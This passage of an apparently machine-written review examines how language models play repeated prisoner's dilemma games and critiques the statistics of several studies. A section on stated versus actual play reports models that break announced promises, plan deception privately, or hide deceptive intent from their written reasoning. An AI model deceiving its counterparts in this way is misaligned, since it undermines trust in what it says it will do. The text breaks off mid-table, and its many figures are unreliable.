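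Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs by changing x, the number of points each player got for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points, while a lone defector got 10 + x and a lone cooperator got nothing. Raising x makes cooperation harder to sustain, since the threshold for grim trigger is x/10. Gemini opened with cooperation 50 times out of 50 when x was 0 and 5 times when it was 9. Claude used Forgiver at every value from 0 to 9, even though always defecting against Forgiver is better than cooperating once x is above 5. In a long game, constant defection averages 5 + x points a round, compared with 10 for cooperating. Llama's cooperation after being exploited was 13, 30, 17, 5 and 17 as x rose from 2 to 6.

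In another experiment, the prompt gave the last two rounds, which requires 21 questions. When Claude saw only one round, in which it had exploited its opponent, it always cooperated next, but it never cooperated when it also saw that the round before was mutual cooperation. The measured strategy therefore depends partly on how much history the experimenter shows.

Finally, the models played real ten-round games, one for each of the 15 possible pairings. When told in the prompt that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of each of its games, while the others still cooperated throughout. Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models used backward induction. But cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is about the best reply to opponents that retaliate, so these games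 do not show how far ahead GPT-5 could reason.

These findings concern models from 2024 and 2025. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's, so newer models from the same companies may play very differently.

### Mixing, noise or a different rule in each game

If a model cooperates after some mutual defections but not others, its strategy may be probabilistic, like generous tit-for-tat. It may instead have a fixed rule and depart from it because of random token sampling, or follow a fixed rule within each game that changes between games.

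The last possibility can change the payoffs greatly. A model that cooperates throughout half of its games and defects throughout the rest would have a cooperation rate of 50%, and so would one that tosses a coin to choose its move in every round. In 50-round games against grim trigger, the first would average 2.04 points a round and the second 0.64.

To tell them apart, a researcher needs several responses to the same outcome within one game. If an outcome occurs four times, the coin-tosser makes the same choice all four times in one game out of eight, while the other model does so in every game. Separate requests like those of Pal and colleagues cannot show this difference, because each answer comes from a new conversation.

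A model can keep to one rule by reading its own earlier moves, or because some detail of the prompt stays the same throughout a game. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models in matching pennies, a one-round game in which one player wants the two moves to match and the other wants them to differ. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either move, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed one in all 1,440 answers in the matching role. Each move was listed first equally often, so the model chose each one 50% of the time although it never randomized. In a repeated game where the order changes every round, as in Affonso's, such a model would appear to choose at random. Researchers can detect this by recording the labels and their order with every move.

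Deliberate mixing and sampling noise are harder to separate. A model that cooperates 90% of the time after some outcome has the same expected payoff whether the other 10% is deliberate or noise. The difference matters for predicting what happens when the experiment changes. Lowering the temperature should remove noise, and changing the payoffs should change how often a deliberate mixer cooperates. Departures from tit-for-tat in both directions also suggest noise, since generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections but never defects after cooperation. None of these signs is conclusive alone, because noise is greatest where a model is nearly undecided, which may be after only one outcome.

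Pal and colleagues' settings make the question especially difficult. They used a temperature of zero for every model except GPT-5, which had a fixed seed and high reasoning effort. Llama had to answer with one letter, and at temperature zero that letter varies only if L and R are almost equally probable (unless the service was running more than one version of the model). Its 13 cooperative answers after being exploited and 28 after mutual defection may therefore both reflect a probability of cooperating near 50% at temperature 1. But a count of 0 or 50 could come from a probability of 40% or 60%. With an open model such as Llama, a researcher can avoid the problem by reading the probabilities of the two letters directly.

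### Histories that seldom occur

Asking about each outcome directly has a clear advantage because some outcomes rarely arise in play. Estimating a 10% forgiveness rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 0.1 × 0.9/0.02² = 225 defections by the opponent. A random player produces 24 or 25 usable defections in a 50-round game, so about nine games are enough. An opponent that defects in 2% of rounds produces about one per game, so the same precision takes about 230 games. If the model chooses a rule for each game, several defections in one game give little more information than one.

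When both players cooperate in every round, their moves are the same under tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Forgiver, win-stay-lose-shift and always cooperate, so the strategies can't be told apart. Huynh and colleagues faced this problem in an earlier paper, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), where they trained a program to classify models' moves in ten-round games. It labelled 34.1% of GPT-4o's play as win-stay-lose-shift and 26.4% as always cooperate. Grim trigger was not among the program's four categories, so these results don't necessarily contradict Pal and colleagues, who found grim trigger.

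Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, avoided the problem by having models play 100-round games against random players with various rates of cooperation, which gave the models many defections to respond to. Fontana and colleagues then estimated which known strategies best explained each model's moves.

### Models told to choose at random

To mix deliberately, a model must carry out the probabilities it has chosen. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate requests for each probability. When asked to answer "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 2% of the time. All eight models almost always gave whichever answer was meant to be more likely, and raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum made essentially no difference. If a model with this tendency tries to forgive 10% of defections,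 it will in practice play ordinary tit-for-tat.

The problem extends beyond choices between two options. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 probability distributions. When they requested each number separately, 10 of the models failed the statistical test for every distribution. The prompt's language can also matter. In one test in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 chose fairly evenly when prompted in English but showed no randomness when prompted in Chinese.

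Foster found that reasoning did not help. Three of the models reasoned about matching pennies, and in all 48 of their replies that Foster read and classified, they worked out the right probabilities and then argued for a single move. In a separate task that prescribed unequal probabilities, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the option with the higher probability.

Showing models their earlier choices, as a repeated game normally does, produced a different error. Foster had them make ten choices in a row with a prescribed probability of 50%. Gemma 4 chose each option exactly five times in all 48 sequences, when independent draws would do so in about 12. Five of the six models switched options from one choice to the next between 80% and 99% of the time. On average they chose each option about half the time, but an opponent could easily have predicted their next move. This regularity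 also makes games more alike than random play would, and it invalidates payoff calculations that assume an independent draw each round.

A random-number tool largely solved the problem. With it, the average error across nine prescribed probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would produce. In matching pennies, however, the tool was optional, and Gemma 4 used it for only 7% of decisions when the payoffs were unequal enough to favour one move. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes a method without a tool, in which the model writes a random string and then derives its choice from it. This made a model harder to exploit in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that looked for patterns.

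An experimenter who wants a model to play generous tit-for-tat should therefore supply the random number, or ask the model only for the probability and let the program make the draw. Either approach tests the model's choice of strategy separately from its ability to randomise.

### Whether models play as they say they would

Pal and colleagues' questions describe situations that the model did not reach through its own play, and they include less history than a real game would. More history can change how a model reasons. In an example from *The Memory Curse*, Llama 4 Scout played the traveler's dilemma, another game in which each player can gain by undercutting the other. Given two rounds of history, it weighed the gain from undercutting against punishment in later rounds, but given 80, it treated the whole history as a stable pattern of cooperation and cited tit-for-tat.

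The real ten-round games only weakly check the elicited strategies. No model defected before the last round, so the games tested the opening move and the response to mutual cooperation, but not the responses to defection. Even Gemini's opening move is uncertain. It cooperated on all six of its first moves in games of at least ten rounds, which would happen 30% of the time if its true rate were the elicited 82%.

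Asking a model to describe its strategy in words is riskier than asking for its next move, because its play does not always match its description. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people and AI partners could chat before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The AI partners stated an identifiable rule, most often tit-for-tat, in 98% of cases, compared with 21% for the people. But *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a game in which Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated.

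Some of these broken promises are deliberate. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded each model's private plan, public announcement and final move. In the games with the most deception, over 90% of departures from the announcement were already in the private plan. The same model could be completely honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. Other departures may be oversights. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), GPT-5 Nano announced that it would take one fish from a shared lake, then took five without mentioning the announcement in its reasoning. The reasoning also left out the announcement in 4,724 of the study's 8,815 broken promises.

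A model may use an announcement to mislead the other player, but Pal and colleagues asked for the move itself, so this evidence counts less against their method. One could test the method directly by eliciting a model's strategy and then having the model play full games against a random player, which would produce all four outcomes. If the model's responses in those games differ from the elicited ones by more than sampling error, the calculated payoffs do not describe how it plays.

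## One tournament per stopping probability: evolutionary contests among models and classical strategies

Pal and colleagues calculated tournament scores from the moves that models said they would make. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models play tournaments and used the scores to set how many copies of each player entered the next phase. They ran each tournament once, so they have thousands of moves but only one evolutionary outcome per condition.

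### Seven tournaments

Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of 12 players. Ten of the players were classical strategies, including tit-for-tat, suspicious tit-for-tat (which opens with defection), a random player and a "Bayesian" program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using. The other two were a model from OpenAI and a Gemini model from Google. Each of the five phases consisted of 276 games (24 × 23/2), one between each pair of agents.

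Each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last, depending on the tournament, and no game went past round 30. The prompt contained this probability, the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the moves so far in the current game. The model had to give a short rationale and then its move.

Two tournaments used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the rest used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tournaments with the newer models included a "mutation" tournament, which put a random player back into the population in every phase, and a "showdown" between 20 agents: four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and the random player. The models made 31,949 moves across all the tournaments.

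### How scores become copies

A strategy's fitness is its average number of points per move in a phase. Its provisional number of copies in the next phase is

old number × (own fitness / average fitness)²,

where the average counts each strategy once, however many copies it has. The program rounds the result to a whole number. If the total is then too high, it removes copies of the lowest scorer, and if the total is too low, it adds copies of the highest.

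Suppose the average fitness is 2.5. Two copies that score 2.80 become 2 × 1.12² = 2.51, which rounds to three, while two copies that score 2.79 become 2.49, which rounds to two. A gap of 0.01 points therefore gives one strategy 50% more copies than the other. Rounding can also hide a large gap, because two copies stay at two whenever their fitness is between about 87% and 112% of the average. The final adjustment gives all vacant places to the top scorer, even if its lead is tiny.

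### The results

| Tournament | Gemini cooperation | OpenAI cooperation | Gemini points per move | OpenAI points per move | Final copies, Gemini and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2.543 | 2.669 | 2 and 2 |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2.560 | 2.565 | 2 and 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2.793 | 2.803 | 2 and 3 |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2.718 | 2.657 | 2 and 2 |
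| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 2.207 | 2.171 | 16 and 0 |
| Newer models, 10% with mutation | 84.4% | 87.3% | 2.825 | 2.745 | 3 and 2 |

The Bayesian program did best in the main tournament with the newer models and a 10% stopping probability, finishing with seven copies. In the showdown, the Bayesian program and Gemini finished with six copies each, Claude with five and OpenAI's model with three.

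With the newer models and a 25% chance of stopping, the population never changed. The rounding rule would produce this result if all 12 strategies stayed within about 12% of the average, yet Payne and Alloui-Cros call 25% an "equilibrium sweet spot". They also write that the older OpenAI model declined at 25%, but their table shows two copies of it throughout.

### Extinction at a 75% chance of stopping

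When the chance of stopping is 75%, three-quarters of games last a single round, and the continuation probability of 0.25 is far below the thresholds for sustaining cooperation. Gemini almost always defected, while OpenAI's model cooperated in the first round of all its roughly 90 games, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Their average scores, 2.207 and 2.171, are close even though OpenAI's model was eliminated after phase 2 and Gemini played on. Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that Gemini only had to beat the population average in each phase. The two averages also cover different phases, since Gemini's includes later ones in which nearly everyone defected and earned 1 point per move. The table shows the expected points in the first round of a game, calculated from the reported populations on the assumption that Gemini always defects and the Bayesian program opens with cooperation.

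| Phase | Copies of Gemini | Copies of OpenAI's model | Points for defecting | Points for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.30 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.61 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 2.39 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 17 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the two phases that both models played, defecting earned nearly 2 points more in the first round than cooperating, so OpenAI's model would almost certainly die out in a rerun too.

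The timing of the OpenAI model's elimination depended more on luck. Most of the classical strategies also open with cooperation, so in a one-round game they play exactly as OpenAI's model does. Only the minority of longer games and the random player's moves could make their results differ. Tit-for-tat disappeared at the same time as OpenAI's model, two other strategies disappeared a phase earlier, and one that alternates between cooperating and defecting lasted a phase longer.

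A strategy could also succeed in this tournament without reasoning about how long the game would last. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which follows a fixed rule, grew from two copies to eight because it opens with defection.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe OpenAI's cooperation rate as having "skyrocketed" to 95.7%, but much of the rise probably comes from the shorter games, which gave the model few chances to retaliate. The model defected five times, so a 95.7% cooperation rate implies about 116 moves (the text gives 194). Its two copies made 92 opening moves over two phases, all cooperative, and it cooperated in roughly 80% of the remaining 24 or so moves. Gemini's fall from 76.8% to 2.2% does reflect a change in behaviour, because Gemini changed its opening move.

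### The same first phase, played twice

The main 10% tournament and the mutation tournament started with the same models, the same 24 agents and the same stopping probability. Their first phases therefore repeat the same experiment, although Payne and Alloui-Cros do not use them this way. These are the numbers of copies that followed:

| Population | Bayesian | Gemini | OpenAI | Generous tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
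|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, main tournament | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Phase 2, mutation tournament | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Phase 5, main tournament | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Phase 5, mutation tournament | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

After one phase, the two tournaments already differed in three of the 24 places, and swapping in one random player could explain only one of those differences. The differences carry over because each phase starts with the population left by the previous one. Gemini finished ahead of OpenAI's model in one tournament and behind it in the other. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this to Gemini's greater flexibility in a noisy environment, but chance in the first phase may be enough to explain it.

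Game length alone can produce such luck. Suppose a strategy's two copies earn 3 points per move in 36 of their 46 games and 1 point per move in the other ten. Its expected fitness is 2.57, but it will score less if the ten bad games are long. With a 10% chance of stopping, the variation in game length gives its fitness a standard error of about 0.10 points, ten times the gap between two copies and three in the earlier example.

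Total scores are even noisier. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the newer Gemini model averaged 37.65 points per game over 20 games, compared with 29.34 for the older one over 38. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the difference to the newer model's steadier cooperation. But for a player earning 3 points per move, random game lengths alone would give the difference a standard error of 6.7 points, so the 8.3-point gap is weak evidence.

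### The stated lengths and the 30-round cap

The game lengths that Payne and Alloui-Cros give understate this variation. With stopping probability p and a cap of 30 rounds, a game lasts (1 − (1 − p)³⁰)/p rounds on average.

| Chance of stopping | Length as stated | Average length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 ± 3 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| 25% | 3 ± 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 1.3 ± 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

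The stated averages of 9 and 3 rounds match what you get by ignoring the cap and leaving out the first round, while the 1.3 includes the first round. The reported totals support the corrected averages. Dividing the models' moves by the number of games they played gives 9.2 and 10.0 rounds per game in two of the tournaments with a 10% stopping probability, and 3.9 and 3.8 in the two with a 25% probability.

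A cap on random stopping keeps a few very long games from dominating the results and the cost. At a 10% stopping probability, the cap here shortens the average game from 10 rounds to 9.6. Whether it changes the incentive to cooperate depends on whether the players are told about it. A model not told about the cap faces the same choice in round 29 as in round 1. Payne and Alloui-Cros do not include the cap in their list of what the prompt contained.

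If both players know the cap, round 30 is a certain last round and backward induction again predicts defection throughout. In practice, the effect could be small. With a 10% chance of stopping, the best reply to tit-for-tat or grim trigger is to cooperate for 29 rounds and defect in the 30th. Only 4.7% of games get that far, so knowing about the cap adds an average of 2 × 0.047 = 0.09 points per game.

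### Conditional cooperation taken from play

Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated each model's "strategic fingerprint", which is how often it cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Pal and colleagues had obtained the same four probabilities by asking models directly. A fingerprint calculated from play also depends on which situations the opponents create.

The table shows how often the newer models cooperated after being exploited (the model had cooperated and its opponent defected) and after exploiting the opponent.

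| Tournament | OpenAI, after being exploited | OpenAI, after exploiting | Gemini, after being exploited | Gemini, after exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 3.4% | 20.2% |
| 10% with mutation | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| 10%, showdown | 47.3% | 32.3% | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 1.7% | 12.8% |
| 75% | 16.7% | no cases | 0% | 0% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the higher forgiveness in the mutation tournament as adaptation to noise, and the high cooperation in the showdown as a response to more sophisticated opponents. But the models saw only the moves of the current game, so they could not know that a random player kept returning or who else was in the tournament.

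The differences between the three 10% tournaments must therefore come from chance or from the games the models happened to play. The profile counts a single defection after ten rounds of cooperation the same as one by an opponent that defects half the time, though a model may well treat them differently. OpenAI's forgiveness ranged from 15.5% to 47.3% at the same stopping probability, so its rise from 15.5% to 18.5% between the 10% and 25% tournaments is weak evidence that the horizon affected it.

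Some entries also rest on very few moves. OpenAI's 16.7% at a 75% chance of stopping is one case in six, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 64%. Gemini's fall from 3.4% to 1.7%, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as growing ruthlessness, could reflect a handful of decisions, since one case in 59 or two in 118 would give 1.7%.

### Whether the models reason about the horizon

The best evidence that Gemini took the horizon into account is that it nearly stopped cooperating when the stopping probability in the prompt rose to 75%. Payne and Alloui-Cros go further and argue that the models' written reasoning is "instrumental", meaning that it helps to produce the move.

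Two language models labeled about 3,200 randomly chosen rationales for whether they mentioned the horizon and whether they contained a hypothesis about the opponent. The two models agreed on 84% of the horizon labels. Where they agreed, Gemini's rationales mentioned the horizon 65% of the time when the chance of stopping was 10%, 55% when it was 25% and 99% when it was 75%. The figures for OpenAI's model were 58%, 43% and 30%.

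Gemini's 99% is 146 of 148 rationales, but OpenAI's 30% is three of only ten, because its model died out so early. The 95% interval for OpenAI's figure runs from 7% to 65%, which is too wide to establish that the model considered the horizon less as games got shorter.

In the 25% tournament, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the moves where it mentioned the horizon and 81.6% of those where it did not. This fits the claim that the reasoning matters, but an opponent's recent defection could have led Gemini both to mention the horizon and to retaliate. In the main 10% tournament, the two rates were nearly equal.

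Mistakes are better evidence of whether the models' reasoning guides their moves. In one game with a 75% chance of stopping, Gemini calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated. This was its only cooperative move among the 146 in that tournament whose rationales mentioned the horizon. In another game, OpenAI's model cooperated after writing that its opponent had always done so, although the opponent had just defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model that chose its move first and explained it afterwards would have been more likely to defect. But a model already inclined to cooperate might also make such a mistake while justifying its choice.

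A more direct test is to change the reasoning and measure the effect. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) did this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, using 250 prisoner's dilemma games played by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They removed single sentences from the model's reasoning and measured how its later predictions changed. They also asked it, partway through the reasoning, which strategy it was facing and what it would play. Its answer about the opponent usually settled before its choice of move, which typically became final only after 98% of the text. This supports the idea that reasoning can shape a move, although the experiment did not vary the horizon.

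A model's written reasoning can also leave out what decides its move. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), the same three researchers told some copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B to deceive their opponents. A classifier given these agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at identifying which promises of cooperation they meant to keep. A classifier given the model's internal activations identified them perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere.

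### Running evolution more than once

A single tournament that ends in extinction is compatible with any true probability of extinction from 2.5% upwards. If all 20 of 20 tournaments ended that way, the lower limit would be 83%. Running the tournament with a 75% stopping probability 20 times would take about 31,000 model moves, roughly as many as Payne and Alloui-Cros collected in their whole study.

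In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write strategies as computer programs, which made the contests easy to repeat. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each prompt style. In each of 500 runs per condition, a population of 12 agents then evolved until only one of these attitudes remained.

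With Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies and the standard prompt, the cooperative attitude won 49% of runs, the neutral one 49% and the aggressive one 2%. In a single run, chance would largely have decided which of the first two won. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperative strategies seemed to win more often over 100 runs when the program randomly flipped some moves, but over 500 runs their win rate was 6 percentage points lower with the flips than without them.

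Zúñiga Bolívar cites Payne and Alloui-Cros as independent support for differences between companies, but the results agree only partly. With the standard prompt and equal starting numbers, the aggressive attitude won about 2% of runs for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 500 runs reuse one set of strategies per model and prompt, so they do not show how much the results would change if the models wrote new ones.

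Researchers can also estimate evolutionary outcomes from recorded games. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had neutral, benevolent and deceptive Gemma agents play 15 games in each pairing, then resampled the games 2,000 times and calculated which populations would be stable each time. Without communication, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the resamples and an all-deceptive one in 26%, so both were stable in some resamples. Huynh and colleagues, in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, instead calculated how likely one model is to take over a population of another, and used this to estimate how common each model would be in the long run. Payne and Alloui-Cros have published their move-by-move records, so others could try similar calculations on them.

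*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* comes closest to a rerun of the 2025 tournaments. It used five-phase evolutionary tournaments with 12 language models, 13 classical strategies and three learning algorithms. Most of the models kept cooperating even when games were short. Only GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, adapted well to game length, whereas in the 2025 tournaments Google's model had adapted and OpenAI's had not.

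Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, nevertheless sees "striking parallels" between the 2025 fingerprints and the behaviour of newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models; with one, it won six of eight. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives a p-value of 0.06 for each change. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

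## Fixed and random endings compared in the same experiment

Unlike Payne's simulated crises, a fair comparison of two endings changes the ending and as little else as possible.

### What has to stay the same

The payoffs must be the same under both endings, because they determine how likely another round must be before cooperation can be worthwhile. The models, their opponents and the temperature should also stay the same. The prompt should differ only in the sentences that describe the ending.

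Expected length is harder to hold constant. A game with a continuation probability (δ) of 0.75 lasts four rounds on average, the same as a fixed four-round game, but only in the first round do players under both rules expect the same number of further rounds, which is three. After round 3, a player in the fixed game has one more round to play, while a player whose randomly ending game is in round 3 still expects three more.

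First-round moves therefore give the cleanest comparison, as in Dal Bó's analysis. If a researcher pools all rounds, an average of 32% of the moves in the randomly ending games come from round 5 or later, which the fixed games never reach.

The difference in wording can itself affect how players behave. To measure this effect, an experimenter can include a condition with a continuation probability of zero, which is the same game as a fixed length of one round. The incentives in these two conditions are identical, so any difference in behavior is due to the description or chance.

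### Six models in place of the students

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment with language models, including this one-round check. They kept his continuation probabilities (0, 0.5 and 0.75), his fixed lengths (one, two and four rounds) and the first of his two sets of payoffs, in which mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points and mutual defection earned each 35. The prompt told each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, and would earn a dollar for every 200 points.

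The players were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all at temperature 1. Each session had 24 players, four copies of each model, and every copy played four games per condition against different opponents. Zheng and colleagues ran two sessions for each kind of ending, and the second reversed the order of the conditions. Each model made 32 choices in each one-round condition (4 copies × 4 games × 2 sessions).

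The table gives the share of cooperative moves over all rounds, with Dal Bó's figures for people.

| Expected rounds | People, fixed | People, random | Models, fixed | Models, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 9.2% | 16.1% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

Among the models, the random ending raised cooperation by 17 percentage points even when there was only one round (first row), and by 17 and 14 points in the longer games. Among people, it made almost no difference with one round and added 17 and 16 points in the longer games. The prospect of further rounds cannot explain the models' one-round increase, which contradicts Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that models, like people, cooperate more when they may meet again. They notice this odd result and suggest that wording about the future may lead models to cooperate regardless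 of the incentives.

The comparison with people is also less exact than it appears, because Dal Bó's figures leave out each person's first three games and combine two sets of payoffs, whereas the models played only four games per condition, all with the less favourable set.

### Two models produce the whole gap

The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Fixed, 1 round | δ = 0 | Fixed, 2 rounds | δ = 0.5 | Fixed, 4 rounds | δ = 0.75 |
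|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 25.0% | 100% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 65.2% | 40.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 48.4% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Without the two Claude models, the random ending has no consistent effect on average cooperation, which changes by +1, +4 and −4 points for expected lengths of one, two and four rounds.

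Zheng and colleagues give no standard errors, but the counts allow a rough significance test. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 12 of 32 one-round games with the fixed wording and in all 32 with the random wording. Each wording was tested on only eight copies of the model, and the four choices each copy made may be related. In the worst case, each copy made the same choice all four times, so three of eight copies cooperated with the fixed wording and all eight with the random wording. Fisher's exact test still gives a p-value of 0.03. For Claude 3.7, the same worst case is two copies against five, with a p-value of 0.31, so its 37.5-point gap could more easily be due to chance.

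When the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, people cooperated more, but the models' average cooperation rate fell from 38.4% to 37.8%. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that models respond to whether the game may continue but not to how likely that is. The drop is larger, from 41.2% to 36.6%, if each model counts equally. In the fixed games, where every model played the same number of rounds, the two ways of averaging agree, so the models probably played different numbers of rounds when the ending was random.

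The pooled cooperation rate could also fall without the models valuing the future less. Longer games contain more late rounds, and once one player has defected, the rest of the game may consist mostly of retaliation. A model could cooperate in the first round more often at 0.75 and still cooperate less overall. First-round figures would settle this, but Zheng and colleagues do not report them.

### Two hundred guaranteed rounds

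Games with random endings and a short average length produce uneven amounts of data. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a quarter of games last one round and about a third last more than four. An experimenter can guarantee a minimum amount of data from every game by having a fixed number of rounds played before the random draws start.

In a 2026 experiment, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, played the prisoner's dilemma and four other games against each other, with 20 games per condition. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds. After round 200 and every later round, it continued with probability 0.75. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator lost 5.

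The random part adds three rounds on average, so the expected length is 203 rounds. Here is how many rounds a player can expect after the current one, compared with a fixed game of 203 rounds:

| Current round | Guaranteed rounds, then random | Fixed at 203 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 202 |
| 100 | 103 | 103 |
| 200 | 3 | 3 |
| 202 | 3 | 1 |
| 203 | 3 | 0 |

The ending gives players little reason to defect in early rounds because so much of the game is still to come. Against grim trigger, a player who defects in round 1 gains 2 points but loses 3 in each of the next 202 rounds, or 606 in all. A player who first defects in round 200 also gains 2 points but loses an expected 9.

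This also means that the guaranteed rounds differ from ordinary random stopping, where a player who defects in any round, including the first, loses an expected 9 points. Fréchette and Yuksel corrected for this in their experiment with people by shrinking the payoffs during the guaranteed rounds. Without such a correction, cooperation in round 50 shows only that players cooperate when many rounds remain, which they would also do with a fixed ending.

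The effect of the ending should therefore appear late. The Qwen experiment measured play in rounds 190–200, which every game reached. If the fixed-length control lasted 203 rounds, this window would miss its last three rounds, where defection is most likely. Extending the window would make the data uneven again, since only about 15 of 20 random games would reach round 201 and about eight would reach round 203. If the control lasted exactly 200 rounds, the window would include its last round, but a player who defected only then would still have cooperated in 10 of the 11 rounds, or 91%. It would be better to report each round separately.

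### What rounds 190–200 show

The experiment compared three ways of choosing a move. In the first, Qwen answered directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's move before choosing its own. In the third, Qwen only named the strategy the opponent seemed to be following, and a planning program simulated possible replies and picked the best.

The results for the prisoner's dilemma are below. "Either equilibrium" counts rounds in which both players cooperated or both defected. "Cooperative path" counts only rounds of mutual cooperation, after a prompt that told the players to expect a cooperative opponent. In the last two rows, the players had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations.

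| Measure | Direct answer | Prediction first | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative path | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Either equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative path, payoffs unknown | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |

The perfect scores for either equilibrium are weak evidence of cooperation, because two players who always defect also score 100%. The methods differ sharply on the cooperative path. But the planner's success is largely due to the program, which takes the future into account by simulating later rounds, since Qwen never chose a move in that condition.

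None of these figures compares one ending with another. The experiment was meant to measure the effect of the ending by comparing random-ending games with a fixed-length control, but neither the results nor the appendix on choosing the control's length gives figures for the control.

The length proposed there would not work in any case. It comes from the lowest continuation probability that can sustain cooperation, which is 0.4 with these payoffs. That gives an expected length of 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 rounds, rounded up to two. A two-round game ends long before rounds 190–200 and is too short to match a game that lasts 203 rounds on average.

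### What 20 out of 20 can establish

Many of these results are unanimous, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 20 games can't establish the true rate exactly. An exact interval avoids this problem by including every rate that could plausibly have produced the result.

Suppose all 20 games are successes. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is p²⁰. A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the lower limit is the rate at which 20 successes in a row would happen 2.5% of the time:

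p²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/20) = 0.832.

A method that fails in one game out of six could therefore still produce 20 successes. For other results, the calculation adds the probabilities of the observed number of successes and all more extreme numbers. This calculation gives the Clopper–Pearson interval.

| Successes in 20 games | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 16.8% |
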